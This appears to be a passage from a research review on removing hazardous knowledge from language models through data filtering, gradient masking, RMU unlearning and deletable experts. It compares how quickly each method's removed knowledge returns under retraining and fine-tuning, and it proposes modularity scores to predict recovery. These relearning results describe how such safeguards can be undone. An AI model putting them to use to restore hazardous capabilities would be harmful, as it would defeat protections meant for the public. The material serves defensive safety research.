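| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

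After deletion, the model needed seven times as many steps to relearn biology as the model treated with RMU, and as many as a model that had seen almost no biology. Relearning took two thirds as many biology tokens as the original training data, which contained about 137 million. This is good evidence that deletion removed the function.

The small advantage over the weak filter is less certain. All the step counts are multiples of 25, so a difference of 25 may be a single measurement interval. General damage to the model may also explain the advantage. When Shilov and colleagues compared their model with a weakly filtered model stopped early in training at the same retain loss, the two recovery curves converged in the later stages.

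Biology in this model is the best supported case of a removable function, by the definition used. Its module is known, deleting the module harms biology much more than other subjects, and the function returns as slowly as in a network that barely learned it. Doubts remain because the model is small, biology was more common in its training data than dangerous knowledge would be in a real model's, and loss on Wikipedia articles is only a proxy for the ability to use the knowledge. Neither deletion nor filtering prevents a user from putting the missing information in the prompt.

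### Removable experts

Work in 2026 has moved towards deleting larger units. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) presents GRAM, which has a large core block that is always active and smaller experts for separate capabilities. Several experts can be active at once, so an engineer could delete any combination of them from a single trained model. Data filtering, which the paper uses as its gold standard for robust removal, would need a separate training run for each combination, or 32 runs for five removable capabilities.

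*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) combines the two ideas in a mixture-of-experts model. It adds new experts, uses gradient masking to move hazardous knowledge into them, and trains the router to treat hazardous and ordinary text differently. Authorized users get the full model, and the public gets a version without those experts. Deleting the experts had to be combined with a light RMU cleanup to remove the knowledge about as well as the strongest unlearning methods did. The need for cleanup suggests some of the knowledge had stayed in shared parts of the model. In both earlier comparisons, RMU was the method that retraining undid most easily.

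In another version from the paper, the full model was trained further before the experts were deleted. After standard fine-tuning, this version had the lowest score on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, among the methods that left a usable model. Standard fine-tuning is a milder challenge than deliberately retraining on hazardous text.

Shared parameters can make deletion incomplete even when engineers build the experts separately. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) merges several specialized language models into one, keeping each model's feed-forward blocks as experts and averaging the other parameters. As experts are removed, the merged model's predictions approach those of the last expert left. The version that keeps the average over all the original models performs better after removals, but the paper recommends it only where unlearning need not be perfect,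 because that average still includes the deleted models' parameters.

### Measuring structure and recovery together

Golechha and colleagues raised a structural score but did not test recovery. Cloud and colleagues and Shilov and colleagues did test it, but they judged their models by loss rather than by a structural score. None of these studies can therefore show whether a higher score makes a function slower to return. One can still calculate part of what a score would show about the biology module.

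In a transformer, each weight in a layer links a neuron or attention head to an entry of the residual stream, the running total that all layers share. Two neurons in the same layer have no direct connection. If the residual stream is counted as part of the rest of the network, every weight of the biology module leads out of it, so its term in the n-cut is 1, the worst possible value. If the module holds 2% of the total weight, the whole division has an n-cut of 1.01 and a Q of −0.0002, about what a random division would give. Any module whose weights all lead out of it would get the same scores at the same share of the weight, whether or not training had separated its function and made it removable.

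A fairer graph would connect neurons in different layers directly, with a strength that depends on how much one writes to the entries that the other reads. The n-cut would still have a weakness on this graph, because it ignores the direction of connections. A biology module may have many strong incoming connections because it depends heavily on the rest of the network for grammar and general facts, but deleting it does little harm to other functions if they make little use of its output. A score for deletion should therefore penalize strong connections from the module to the rest of the network and largely ignore incoming ones.

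One could test such a score on networks trained with selective gradient masking, which can vary how completely a network confines a function. Training the same model with 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the forget text unlabelled should give different amounts of leakage. One would compute the ordinary n-cut and the directed score for each network, then delete the module and count the training steps until the function recovers. Training half of the networks with an added reward for a high C would show whether better separation in the weights slows this recovery or only makes the network look more modular.
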